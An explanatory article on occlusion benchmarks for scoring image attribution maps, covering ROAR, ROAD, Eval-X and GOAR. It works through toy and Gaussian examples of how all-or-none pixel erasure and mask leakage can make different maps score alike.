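# All-or-none pixel erasure in attribution benchmarks, and how intact pixels can hide accuracy drops

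## How occlusion benchmarks score attribution maps

An attribution map gives each input value a number for how much it contributed to a classifier's output. An image classifier's input values are pixels, so researchers usually display the map as a heatmap over the image. A radiologist might use one to check whether a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays relies on the heart's outline or on something irrelevant elsewhere in the image.

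There are many ways of computing such maps. Three of the best known start from the gradient, which is the rate at which the classifier's score for a class changes when a pixel changes slightly:

- The input gradient is that rate itself, computed for each pixel of the image.
- Integrated gradients averages the rate along a straight path from a reference image, often plain black, to the real image, then multiplies the average by the pixel's distance from its reference value.
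- SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image several times, computes the gradient each time and averages the results.

Different methods can produce conflicting maps for the same model and image, and there is no known correct map to compare them with. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that if researchers knew which inputs mattered to the model, they would not need to estimate their importance. Researchers have therefore developed many indirect tests. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 362 publications on the evaluation of explanations, sorted their metrics into 41 groups and found no consensus on which to use. According to the online catalogue of DFKI, the German research centre behind that review, one of the most common groups consists of tests that disturb the inputs an explanation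 marks as important and measure how the model's predictions change.

### From a map to an accuracy curve

An occlusion benchmark is a test of this kind. It scores attribution maps by erasing the inputs they rank highest (or lowest) and measuring the effect on the classifier. For an image x and its map, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Rank the pixels by their scores, highest first.
2. Choose a share to erase, say 25%, and build a binary mask M with a 1 for every pixel in the top 25% and a 0 for all the others.
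3. Form the erased image (1 − M) ⊙ x, where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. A pixel becomes 0 where M is 1 and keeps its value where M is 0.
4. Do the same to every test image, each with its own map and mask, and measure the classifier's accuracy.
5. Repeat at larger shares and plot accuracy against the share erased. The plot is the accuracy curve.

Zero is the simplest fill value for erased pixels. With another value c, the erased image is (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ c. Normalisation usually subtracts the average colour from image data, so zero then represents the average colour.

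A four-pixel image can show how the scoring works. Its pixels have brightness values of 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, and a toy classifier returns "bright" when their sum exceeds 0.5. The sum is 1.8, and "bright" is the correct label. The gradient of the sum is 1 at every pixel, so the gradient map ranks all four equally. Integrated gradients with a black reference gives each pixel an attribution equal to its brightness, (0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1). A bad map, included for comparison, ranks the pixels in the opposite order, with values (0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.9).

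| Share erased | M from integrated gradients | Erased image | Sum and label | M from the bad map | Erased image | Sum and label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1) | 0.9, bright | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0) | 1.7, bright |
| 50% | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.2, 0, 0.1) | 0.3, dark | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0.9, 0, 0.6, 0) | 1.5, bright |
| 75% | (1, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0.1) | 0.1, dark | (0, 1, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0, 0, 0) | 0.9, bright |
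| 100% | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0, dark | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0, dark |

The label flips after two erasures with integrated gradients but only after all four with the bad map. Over a whole test set, such flips produce a falling accuracy curve, and a map scores better when the curve falls early and steeply.

Erasing the highest-ranked pixels first is called "most relevant first", or MoRF. In the opposite order, "least relevant first" or LeRF, a good map should keep accuracy high for as long as possible. (The right half of the table is also the LeRF run for integrated gradients, since the bad map has the reverse order.) Some authors start from a blank image and add pixels instead. DFKI's catalogue treats this as the same test run backwards, because adding the most relevant pixels first produces the same images as erasing the least relevant first. Authors often reduce the curve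 to one number, such as the area under it or the area between the MoRF and LeRF curves. Hooker and colleagues also score two controls that don't depend on the model, a random ranking and a simple edge detector, and a map that does no better than these is of little use.

### Unfamiliar images and three responses

The procedure takes a classifier trained on ordinary photographs and tests it on photographs full of flat grey holes, although machine learning generally assumes that test data resemble training data. When accuracy falls, the cause may be the loss of informative pixels or merely the strangeness of the holes, which can itself lower accuracy greatly. In Hooker and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, randomly erasing 90% of the pixels left a network with 0.5% accuracy, while a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%.

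Their remedy is ROAR (Remove and Retrain). They compute a map for every training and test image, replace the top-ranked pixels with the channel mean (the dataset's average red, green and blue), and train a new classifier from scratch on the erased training images. They then measure its accuracy on the erased test images. They retrain because a fill colour is uninformative only to a model that has learned to treat it as uninformative. Because two training runs never produce quite the same model, they train five for each ranking method and each share of pixels erased. Testing 18 ranking methods on three image collections required 540 altered datasets.

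Hooker and colleagues also tested retraining on artificial data with a known answer. Each example has 16 values, only four of which carry the class, and they erased the values in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it stayed level until 75% of the values, all twelve uninformative ones, were gone. The advantage of retraining is less clear than this result suggests, because all 16 values contain the same random disturbance in different proportions. A linear model can use the twelve values that don't carry the class to estimate that disturbance and subtract it from the other four, so the original model did rely on them. Retraining measures how much class information is left in the data, which is not quite what the original model used, and Hooker and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the model they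 score is no longer the one that produced the maps. DFKI's catalogue adds that such tests assess an attribution method on average, not the map of any single image.

Retraining also introduces a problem called mask leakage, in which the retrained classifier gets class information from the pattern of erased pixels or from the perturbation itself. Suppose the two classes are "object on the left" and "object on the right", and a good map marks the object. Erasing the marked pixels removes the object but leaves a hole in the same place, so a retrained classifier can learn to predict the class from the hole's position. Accuracy then stays high, which makes the good map look bad.

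*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) reports an extreme case with L2X, a method that trains a pixel selector and a classifier together. L2X reached 96.0% accuracy on handwritten digits even when the classifier saw only one pixel per image. One pixel's brightness cannot identify a digit that well, so the selector had in effect classified the digit and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel. ROAR's retrained classifier could likewise learn to infer the class from which pixels were left visible.

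Their alternative, Eval-X, trains one classifier on images in which each pixel is hidden or kept by a separate coin flip. The flips do not depend on the image, so training does not teach the classifier to infer the class from the shape of the mask. The same classifier then scores every map at every share, which avoids retraining. Under Eval-X, the single-pixel selections of L2X scored 11.4%, about chance for ten digits.

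The drawback is that coin flips usually hide about half the image. On a digit of 784 pixels, they usually leave between 362 and 422 visible, so an image with 90% of its pixels erased is very different from the classifier's training images. Unlimited training would solve this in theory. Jethani and colleagues concede that reaching the optimum may be difficult in practice, but when they compared Eval-X with separate models trained for each subset of inputs, the scores were similar.

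Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured the leak directly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they trained a network on the binary masks alone, with no pixel values whatever. For one attribution method it reached almost 80% accuracy, against 85% for a network that had the full images. They account for this with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. With C for the class and x′ for the erased and filled image,

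I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side governs the accuracy a retrained classifier can reach. The first term on the right is the class information in the surviving pixel values, which the benchmark should measure. I(C; M) is the class information in the mask. The subtracted term is the class information the mask adds to what is already in the filled image. If the filling is one fixed colour, anyone can recover the mask by looking for that colour, so the subtracted term drops to zero and all of I(C; M) is included in the left side.

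Rong and colleagues' scheme, ROAD (Remove and Debias), makes the mask hard to recover. It replaces each erased pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little random noise. Each of the four direct neighbours has weight 1/6, and each of the four diagonal ones has weight 1/12. If the direct neighbours all have value 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the filled pixel gets 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5 before noise is added. Where neighbouring pixels are both missing, each value depends on the other, so ROAD solves their equations together. The noise stops a classifier from recognising filled pixels by their exact averages. A network trained to spot filled pixels made almost no errors with the fixed colour and many more with this noisy linear interpolation. The mask remains partly detectable, and Rong and colleagues say that full independence is generally impossible because the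 mask and the surviving pixels both depend on the class.

Replacing the fixed colour with interpolation raised the rank correlation between the MoRF and LeRF rankings of eight attribution methods from −0.01 to 0.61, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical order. With the fixed colour, one SmoothGrad variant had come last in a group of four under MoRF and first under LeRF. Interpolated images also look much more like ordinary ones, and Rong and colleagues found that rankings with and without retraining now correlated at 0.84 for MoRF and 0.94 for LeRF. They concluded that ROAD could skip retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from ROAR's 3,903 seconds to 33.

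*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2024) proposes a benchmark that shifts images gradually instead of erasing pixels. When Park, Seo and colleagues ran ROAD for comparison, they retrained the classifier, although ROAD was designed to avoid retraining. Their ROAD curves therefore combine ROAD's filling with ROAR's training, a combination that took Rong and colleagues 4,686 seconds per method, longer than ROAR itself. Judging by the correlations above, retraining should change the order of the methods only slightly, but it can change the height of the curves because the classifier has been trained on filled-in images.

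### What the three schemes have in common

ROAR, ROAD and Eval-X differ in how they fill erased pixels and train models, but all three use a map only to rank pixels. In the four-pixel example, a map with scores (0.40, 0.10, 0.39, 0.09) scores the third pixel almost as high as the first, while integrated gradients score it a third lower than the first. Both maps rank the pixels 1, 3, 2, 4, so they produce the same masks, erased images and result. The taxonomy in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this as the generic pattern for evaluating attributions, in which the map ranks or selects features and the ranking determines the perturbations or retrainings. Other metrics use the sizes of the scores. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) includes one that totals the positive attribution inside a marked region, and notes that the result depends on how a method scales its map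 and where it puts zero.

All three schemes also remove pixels in what Park and colleagues call an "all-or-none" manner. At any given share of removed pixels, each pixel is either fully replaced or intact, meaning that it keeps all its original information. ROAD's filling is less conspicuous than a grey patch, but the replaced pixel still loses its own value, and the surviving neighbours keep all of theirs. The number of replaced pixels grows from step to step, but no pixel is ever partly degraded, although authors sometimes describe the procedure as gradual.

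### Whole-pixel replacement in 2026

This remains the standard way to test a new attribution method. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) uses mean-colour replacement as its primary test, in steps of 10% and in both removal orders, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) fills removed pixels with the dataset's mean colour in 100 steps. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* removes 502 pixels at a time, or 1% of the total, from images 224 pixels wide, and also applies ROAD's interpolation. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses ROAD's interpolation too, and its other test replaces pixels with the channel mean, least relevant first, at 128 levels up to 90%. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports pixel-flipping scores over the first 5% and the first 20% of flips, computed with a public software library.

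Researchers do test how the choice of replacement pixels affects results. When Kakati and Puhan used blurred pixels instead of the mean colour, their method no longer beat its closest competitor. It was statistically no worse on the smaller of two networks and equivalent on the larger. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a breast MRI study, also found that the relative ranking of the two strongest methods depended on the replacement strategy. These tests change only the replacement values, and each pixel is still either fully replaced or left intact. None of these image tests retrains the classifier, so it is still scored on unfamiliar images.

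In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) applied ROAR to two tables of personal and credit data, replacing the top-ranked columns with their training averages and retraining from scratch. The areas under the accuracy curve were about 0.4, and the five attribution methods differed by at most 0.0065 on one table and 0.0091 on the other. Katakam concludes that all five identify comparably important features, but a benchmark that does not separate good maps from bad ones would also produce such close scores.

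Hooker and colleagues had already explained how to read such curves. If accuracy drops, the erased inputs very likely carried information. If it does not, the erased inputs may have been useless to the model, or other pixels may carry the same class information. Mask leakage can also keep accuracy from dropping. A poor map and an excellent one can therefore both produce a flat accuracy curve.

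## The argument that a few intact pixels keep accuracy high

Park and colleagues offer an explanation for why accuracy curves are flat and barely differ between attribution maps. They argue that a retrained classifier needs very little information to tell two classes apart, so accuracy stays high as long as a few informative pixels remain intact. Two maps can therefore rank the most important pixels differently and still get the same score.

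### Two images and a threshold

The argument starts with a dataset of only two images, x₁ from class 0 and x₂ from class 1. ROAR erases the top-ranked pixels in each and retrains the classifier on what remains. Park and colleagues write dx for the list of pixel-by-pixel differences between the two images. They assume the classifier fails only when every difference is too small to use, meaning no larger than a threshold ε.

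A pixel is a relevant coordinate if its difference exceeds ε in absolute value, and irrelevant otherwise. Irrelevant pixels cannot help the classifier, but one relevant pixel is enough for it to classify both images correctly. If eleven pixels are relevant, accuracy therefore falls only once all eleven are erased. Hooker and colleagues had already warned that accuracy in ROAR might not drop until every input in a redundant set had been removed.

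Park and colleagues' example has three pixels with dx = (1, 2, ε), so the first two are relevant and the third is not. One attribution method produces the map (1, 2, 0) for both images, and another produces (2, 1, 0). The first map is almost exactly proportional to dx, so a good benchmark should presumably score it higher.

| Pixels erased | Differences left with map (1, 2, 0) | Classifier | Differences left with map (2, 1, 0) | Classifier |
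|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2, ε) | succeeds | (1, 2, ε) | succeeds |
| 1 | (1, 0, ε) | succeeds | (0, 2, ε) | succeeds |
| 2 | (0, 0, ε) | fails | (0, 0, ε) | fails |

The maps erase different pixels first, but accuracy drops only after two removals for both. Park and colleagues blame all-or-none erasure. After the first removal, each map's second-ranked relevant pixel is still intact, and that pixel alone can keep accuracy high.

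The example avoids mask leakage because both images have the same map and therefore lose the same pixels.

### A change of coordinates

Park and colleagues also object that ROAR's result depends on the coordinates used to describe an image. If a map equals dx exactly and all the relevant differences are positive, ROAR needs as many removals as there are relevant coordinates. But changing the axes can change that number for the same two images. If one axis points along dx, the whole difference lies in a single coordinate, and one removal is enough.

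For the three-pixel example, let p₁ and p₂ be the first two pixel values, and replace them with

a = (p₁ + 2p₂)/√5 and b = (2p₁ − p₂)/√5.

This is a rotation (with a reflection), so it changes no distances and loses no information. The class difference (1, 2) becomes (2.24, 0), so only a is relevant. The map (1, 2) also becomes (2.24, 0), while (2, 1) becomes (1.79, 1.34). Both maps now rank a first, so accuracy drops after one removal instead of two, and both maps still get the same score.

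How serious this complaint is depends on what the map is supposed to represent. An input gradient is a direction in the space of images and rotates along with the axes, so it is odd for its benchmark score to depend on the choice of coordinates. This dependence is less odd for integrated gradients. That method multiplies pixel by pixel, so computing it in rotated coordinates does not generally give the rotated version of the original map. Its attributions are about particular pixels, as is the question a radiologist asks when looking at a heatmap.

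### Does the argument extend to ROAD and Eval-X?

Park and colleagues first presented GOAR at a workshop in 2023. In an appendix to the 2024 version, they extend both complaints to ROAD and Eval-X, but say they have verified the problems only "in the simplest scenario" and leave the general case to future work.

For ROAD they repeat the three-pixel example and again count two removals for each map. A hand check, which is not in their paper, supports the count. In this check, the three pixels are in a row and each erased pixel is filled with the average of its neighbours, without ROAD's small random noise. If pixel 2 is erased first, the difference there becomes (1 + ε)/2. If pixel 1 is erased first, the difference there becomes 2, the same as at pixel 2. The images remain distinguishable in both cases. Once both pixels are erased, all three differences equal ε and the classifier fails. The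 new filling doesn't change the outcome because an average of neighbours adds no information to what the neighbours already contain.

The check assumes that the classifier is retrained on the filled images, but ROAD as Rong and colleagues designed it skips that step. Without retraining, the tie can break. Let x₁ be (0, 0, 0) and x₂ be (1, 2, ε), and let a fixed classifier assign every image to whichever original is nearer. The map (1, 2, 0) erases pixel 2 first, which turns x₂ into roughly (1, 0.5, 0). That is nearer to x₁, so the classifier gets it wrong. The map (2, 1, 0) erases pixel 1 first, which turns x₂ into roughly (2, 2, 0), and the classifier gets it right. ROAD without retraining therefore ranks (1, 2, 0) higher, as Park and colleagues wanted.

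This result depends on the images' values. If they were plus and minus (0.5, 1, ε/2), the fixed classifier would classify both images correctly after one removal with either map. So Park and colleagues' extension holds for ROAD with retraining, the version they ran in their experiments, but only sometimes for ROAD without retraining.

Their argument about Eval-X assumes unlimited training. Eval-X hides each pixel with a coin flip, so its classifier would eventually see every combination of visible pixels that ROAR could leave behind. Jethani and colleagues show that the optimal classifier gives the true class probabilities for any subset of visible pixels. In the two-image example, such a classifier needs only one relevant pixel to identify the class, so the maps score the same.

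The assumption is harmless with three pixels, since each of the eight possible masks appears in an eighth of the training images. But when an image has 64 pixels, the chance that coin flips leave four or fewer visible is about 4 in 100 trillion, so in practice Eval-X's classifier would never train on the nearly empty images that matter most to the argument.

### The same argument with noise

Two fixed images are a poor model of a real dataset, where images of the same class vary. The calculation below adds that variation. It applies a standard formula to the argument of Park and colleagues, but does not come from them or any other cited author.

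Suppose two classes are equally common and each image has d pixels. Every pixel has mean μ in one class and −μ in the other, with independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise of variance σ². *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) gives the best possible classifier for data of this kind. Here, that classifier adds up the pixel values and checks whether the total is positive or negative.

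After k removals, d − k pixels remain. Their sum has mean ±(d − k)μ and standard deviation √(d − k) σ. The classifier errs when noise pushes the sum past zero, so its accuracy is

Φ(√(d − k) μ/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For reference, Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84.1% and Φ(2) is 97.7%. The formula agrees with the general result in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (2023), where the lowest possible error rate for two Gaussian classes is Φ of minus half the distance between their means, measured in units of the noise.

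Park and colleagues built one of their test datasets with d = 64, μ = 1 and σ² = 0.3. For these values the formula gives:

| Pixels left of 64 | Share erased | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 91% | 99.9996% |
| 4 | 94% | 99.99% |
| 2 | 97% | 99.5% |
| 1 | 98% | 96.6% |
| 0 | 100% | 50% |

A benchmark that erases pixels in steps of 10% would record almost perfect accuracy up to 90% erasure, then a sudden fall to chance at 100%. With all 64 pixels intact, the class mean lies 14.6 standard deviations from the decision boundary, but four would be enough for almost perfect accuracy. Erasing pixels reduces this distance long before it noticeably reduces accuracy.

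The formula assumes that the noise in an image does not affect which pixels are erased. This holds for a random ranking and for the input gradient of a linear classifier, which is the same for every image, but not for integrated gradients, whose scores depend on the pixel values.

All 64 pixels are equally informative, so no order of removal is better than another, and any two rankings should give identical curves. Testing whether the benchmark can distinguish a better ranking from a worse one requires pixels that differ in how informative they are. The accuracy is then Φ(s/σ), where s is the square root of the sum of the squared means of the surviving pixels.

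Suppose one pixel has means ±1 and the other has means ±2, with the noise variance still at 0.3. Accuracy is 96.6% after the stronger pixel is erased and 99.99% after the weaker one is erased instead. The two orders no longer tie exactly, but they differ by only 3.4 percentage points, even though one pixel's signal is twice as strong. Their curves would look nearly the same on a plot that runs from 50% to 100%. The difference would still be easy to detect with enough data, since 10,000 test images would produce about 340 errors in the first case and one in the second.

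The size of the gap depends heavily on the noise:

| Noise variance | Both pixels intact | Stronger pixel erased | Weaker pixel erased | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 |
| 0.3 | 100.0% | 96.6% | 100.0% | 3.4 |
| 1 | 98.7% | 84.1% | 97.7% | 13.6 |
| 4 | 86.8% | 69.1% | 84.1% | 15.0 |
| 100 | 58.8% | 54.0% | 57.9% | 3.9 |

With very little noise, either pixel alone is enough, so the two maps tie, as in Park and colleagues' example. With a lot of noise, accuracy is close to chance no matter what the benchmark erases. At noise levels in between, whole-pixel erasure separates the maps quite well. The variance of 0.3 is near the end of the range where it fails to separate them.

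Independent noise is also a strong assumption for images. Rong and colleagues report correlations of 0.89 between directly adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10 and 0.82 between diagonal neighbours. If the noise in every pair of pixels has correlation ρ, the accuracy with m equally informative pixels left is

Φ((μ/σ) √(m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ))).

With μ equal to σ and ρ = 0.89, all 64 pixels give 85.5% accuracy and a single pixel gives 84.1%. If the noise were independent, the 64 pixels would give almost 100%. This example exaggerates the effect, because distant pixels in a photograph are less correlated than adjacent ones, and Rong and colleagues' figures include differences between classes as well as noise. But it shows that an accuracy curve can stay flat even when no pixel identifies the class reliably, as long as a few pixels do nearly as well as the whole image.

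### Three causes of identical scores

Park and colleagues attribute the tie in their example to all-or-none removal, but two maps can score the same for at least three reasons, each with a different remedy.

**The benchmark uses only pixel ranks.** Maps that rank the pixels in the same order, such as (1, 2, 0) and (1, 100, 0), always get the same score, as in the four-pixel example earlier. This is not a factor in Park and colleagues' example, because (1, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0) rank the first two pixels in opposite orders.

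In the two-image example, one intact pixel is enough by assumption, since any difference above ε lets the classifier succeed. Each class has only one image, so nothing varies within a class, and any relevant pixel can replace any other.

A small change to the rule breaks the tie. Suppose the classifier works only if the total distance between the two images, not just the difference at some pixel, exceeds a threshold of 1.5. The map (1, 2, 0) erases pixel 2 first, which leaves a distance of about 1, and the classifier fails after one removal. The map (2, 1, 0) erases pixel 1 first, which leaves a distance of about 2, and the classifier works until the second removal. The benchmark therefore ranks the map with the right proportions higher, although it still erases whole pixels. With a threshold of 2.1, neither pixel would be enough alone, so the classifier would fail after one removal under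 both maps. The maps can tie like this because, with so few pixels, each removal is too large a step.

Larger images do not have that problem. Take 64 pixels with a noise variance of 1, of which 32 have means ±0.4 and 32 have means ±0.1. A single stronger pixel gives only 65.5% accuracy, while all 64 pixels together give 99.0%. All-or-none erasure of the top-ranked half lowers accuracy to 71.4% for a map that ranks the stronger pixels first, but only to 98.8% for a map that ranks the weaker pixels first, a difference of 27 points.

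Pixels can also be useful only in combination. If the class depends on whether two black-or-white pixels match, neither alone helps predict the class, and erasing either one reduces accuracy to chance. Park and colleagues' two-image set-up cannot represent this case, because any pixel that differs between two images is enough to tell them apart.

Whole-pixel erasure is binary, so it leaves the surviving pixels intact, and the tie in the three-pixel example depends on that. The 64-pixel case shows that binary removal produces a tie only if the surviving pixels can replace what is missing. Making removal gradual is not enough to fix this. If a benchmark slowly faded pixel 2 to nothing before starting on pixel 1, pixel 1 would still be intact when pixel 2 was gone. The benchmark has to weaken all the relevant pixels together, by amounts that depend on the map's scores. Park and colleagues' proposal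 does this, and it also removes the reliance on ranks.

Accuracy contributes to the problem because it cannot rise above 100%. In the two-pixel calculation with variance 0.3, erasing the stronger pixel leaves the class means 1.83 standard deviations from the decision boundary, and erasing the weaker one leaves them 3.65 away. The second distance is twice the first, but the accuracy is only 3.4 points higher. A benchmark that measured how far apart the classes remained could distinguish the maps without changing how it erases pixels.

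### What the example assumes about the maps

Both of Park and colleagues' maps rank the two relevant pixels above the irrelevant one. Maps that don't can get very different scores. In a two-pixel example from *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026), each pixel is 0 or 1 at random, and the class is the value of the first. The map (2, 1) erases the first pixel, which reduces accuracy to 50%, while the map (1, 2) erases the second and leaves accuracy at 100%. The same two rankings tied in Park and colleagues' example, but here their scores differ as much as possible.

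Song and colleagues use the example to criticize ROAR in another way. They imagine a model setting that determines which of the two maps appears, then replace both maps with a constant one that always ranks the first pixel higher. The constant map contains no information about the setting, but its ROAR score is better than the original maps' average. So a benchmark that separates maps well may still score them on the wrong property.

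Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, use information theory to arrive at the same condition as Park and colleagues. They argue that ROAR in effect tests whether a map identifies every input that carries class information, because the retrained classifier can use any that remain. They add that a map describes what a model has learned, and a model need not use every informative input.

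Suppose the original classifier in the three-pixel example looks only at pixel 1, which is enough to separate the two images. A perfectly accurate map of that classifier is (1, 0, 0). Pixels 2 and 3 have equal scores, so the benchmark may erase pixel 3 before pixel 2. Accuracy then falls only after all three pixels are removed, and the accurate map does worse than both (1, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0). The example also casts doubt on Park and colleagues' preference for (1, 2, 0), because dx describes the data and not necessarily the classifier.

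Negative scores cause a similar problem, which Cai and colleagues call the "Sign issue". Erasing the highest scores first leaves pixels with strongly negative scores until last, even though they may be very informative. If the class difference is (1, −2, ε), a map that matches it exactly ranks pixel 2 below the irrelevant pixel 3, so it takes three removals to erase both relevant pixels. The map (1, 2, 0) takes only two, even though it has the wrong sign for pixel 2. Park and colleagues define relevance by the size of a difference but rank pixels by their signed scores, so their count of removals holds only when the relevant scores are positive.

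Ranking by absolute value solves the sign problem. Cai and colleagues note that it does not help with redundant pixels that the model ignores, and they propose keeping the top-ranked pixels and erasing the rest. The map (1, 0, 0) then gets a perfect score, because the classifier succeeds with pixel 1 alone. But the maps (1, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0) still tie, because the first keeps pixel 2, the second keeps pixel 1, and either pixel is enough.

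Park and colleagues accept that erasing pixel by pixel is reasonable if the aim is only to rank individual pixels, not to find meaningful directions in the data. That largely answers their complaint about coordinates, since a ranking of pixels means nothing once the pixels are mixed together. They maintain that the other problem remains, and their example supports them, because ROAR gives the same score to two different rankings, (1, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0). This tie is a fault only when the order among the relevant pixels matters. If the aim is only to find which pixels carry class information, both maps are right, because both rank the two relevant pixels above the irrelevant one.

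## How gradual removal works

A benchmark can weaken many pixels at once instead of erasing whole pixels. It can shrink their values, add noise to them, or shift the whole image in the direction opposite to its attribution map. A retrained classifier responds very differently to these three changes.

The calculations below extend the preceding section's accuracy formula for Gaussian data and do not come from any cited work. A pixel with class means ±μ and noise variance σ² contributes μ²/σ², and the best possible accuracy is Φ(√S), where S is the sum of the contributions. The running example has two pixels with means ±1 and ±2, a noise variance of 0.3, and the attribution maps (1, 2) and (2, 1).

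### Shrinking pixel values

Suppose a benchmark multiplies a pixel by a factor c between 0 and 1. The class means shrink from ±μ to ±cμ, but the noise also shrinks from σ to cσ, so the ratio between them stays the same. A retrained classifier can compensate by multiplying its weight for that pixel by 1/c, so the best possible accuracy at c = 0.01 is the same as at c = 1. The information disappears only at c = 0. Fading a pixel towards grey has the same result, because it only adds a constant to the scaled pixel, which the classifier can subtract.

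Processing data cannot add information about where the data came from. This is the data processing inequality, which Song and colleagues apply to attribution maps. If a benchmark's change to an image can be undone, undoing it therefore cannot add class information, so the change cannot have removed any.

Partial fading is still useful when nobody retrains the classifier. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) let each mask value lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The mask blends a pixel with an average colour or random noise, or blurs it. They search for the smallest mask that makes a trained classifier lose confidence in its answer. Its weights are fixed, so it cannot learn to compensate for faded pixels.

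In practice, rounding limits this argument because it destroys information when pixel values shrink too far. An image file with 256 brightness levels has only about three left after its values shrink to a hundredth of their size. When the values shrink less, real networks adapt well. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues trained each network from scratch on photographs with one type of distortion, such as low contrast. The networks outperformed human observers by a large margin on the distortions they had trained on.

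### Adding noise

Random noise drawn anew for every image cannot be undone in this way. If a benchmark adds noise of variance τ² to a pixel, the pixel's contribution falls from μ²/σ² to μ²/(σ² + τ²). The contribution falls smoothly as τ² grows and never reaches zero.

The benchmark can score a map by making each pixel's noise variance proportional to its attribution. With a multiplier of 10, the map (1, 2) gives noise variances of 10 and 20. The contributions are then 1/10.3 and 4/20.3, which sum to 0.294, and the accuracy is Φ(0.542), or 70.6%. The map (2, 1) swaps the variances and gives an accuracy of 74.6%. Both maps mark the same relevant pixels but now get different scores.

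| Multiplier | Accuracy with map (1, 2) | Accuracy with map (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 1 | 94.3% | 97.0% |
| 4 | 80.1% | 84.7% |
| 10 | 70.6% | 74.6% |
| 100 | 56.9% | 58.4% |

With added noise, the widest gap between the maps is about 4.6 points, only slightly more than the 3.4 points from whole-pixel erasure. The main advantage of added noise is that the gap no longer depends on the data already being noisy. When σ² is only 0.03, added noise separates the maps by almost 5 points, while whole-pixel erasure shows no visible difference.

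Much of this benefit comes from lowering accuracy from its ceiling, which can be done without gradual removal. A benchmark could add noise of variance 0.7 to every pixel, regardless of the map, and then erase whole pixels as before. The total noise variance would be 1, and the two maps would differ by 13.6 points after one erasure.

Which map ranks first also depends on how the benchmark converts scores into noise. For a total noise variance of 30, accuracy drops most when the weaker pixel gets 9.9 and the stronger one gets 20.1. The map (1, 2) is therefore almost ideal if the variance is proportional to the scores. If the standard deviation is proportional to them instead, the ideal map is about (1, 1.4). When variance is proportional to the scores, a map with scores ten times as large would add ten times the variance unless the benchmark first rescales all maps to the same total.

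Noise does not prevent mask leakage. Suppose neither pixel carries any class information, and the maps put noise of variance 20 on the first pixel for one class and on the second pixel for the other. A retrained classifier can check which pixel is further from zero. With σ² = 0.3, it would be right 92.3% of the time from the location of the noise alone.

Adding noise gradually is an established technique in attribution research. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) computes maps by blending noise into a network's internal features and finding where the network does not need the original signal. Blending in noise is equivalent to adding it once the classifier is retrained, because the classifier can learn to rescale the blend. Doubling a half-and-half blend of a pixel and noise of variance 1 gives the full pixel plus noise of variance 1. If only a tenth of the blend is the original pixel, the equivalent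 added variance is 81. For text, *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) partly erases words in proportion to their scores.

Noise must be strong to remove the information that a network uses to classify a photograph. In experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, networks trained on one kind of noise still classified more than 70% of images with that noise correctly, where chance was 6.25%. Networks trained on all the other distortions classified only 11 to 14% of those images correctly. Most of the drop in accuracy on noisy images therefore came from unfamiliarity with the noise, which retraining removes.

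### Shifting images against their maps

Park and colleagues' benchmark, GOAR, subtracts the attribution map from the image. In the preceding section's 64-pixel dataset, one class has mean +1 at every pixel and the other has mean −1. An ideal map for an image points from the other class towards its own. Subtracting a fraction α of the class mean moves each image towards the other class, so the means become ±(1 − α) while the noise stays the same. The accuracy is

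Φ(14.6(1 − α)),

where 14.6 is the original distance from each class mean to the decision boundary, in standard deviations.

Accuracy is still 99.8% at α = 0.8. It falls to 92.8% at 0.9, 76.7% at 0.95 and 50% at 1, where the two classes coincide. Above 1, the classes separate again with their positions swapped. A retrained classifier learns the reversed rule, so accuracy is back to 92.8% at α = 1.1. Although removal is gradual in this scheme, accuracy stays nearly flat for a long stretch and then drops steeply, much as it does under whole-pixel erasure.

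Unlike shrinking, a shift removes information, because its direction depends on the class. To undo the shift, the classifier would need to know which way the image had moved, which requires knowing the label it is trying to predict.

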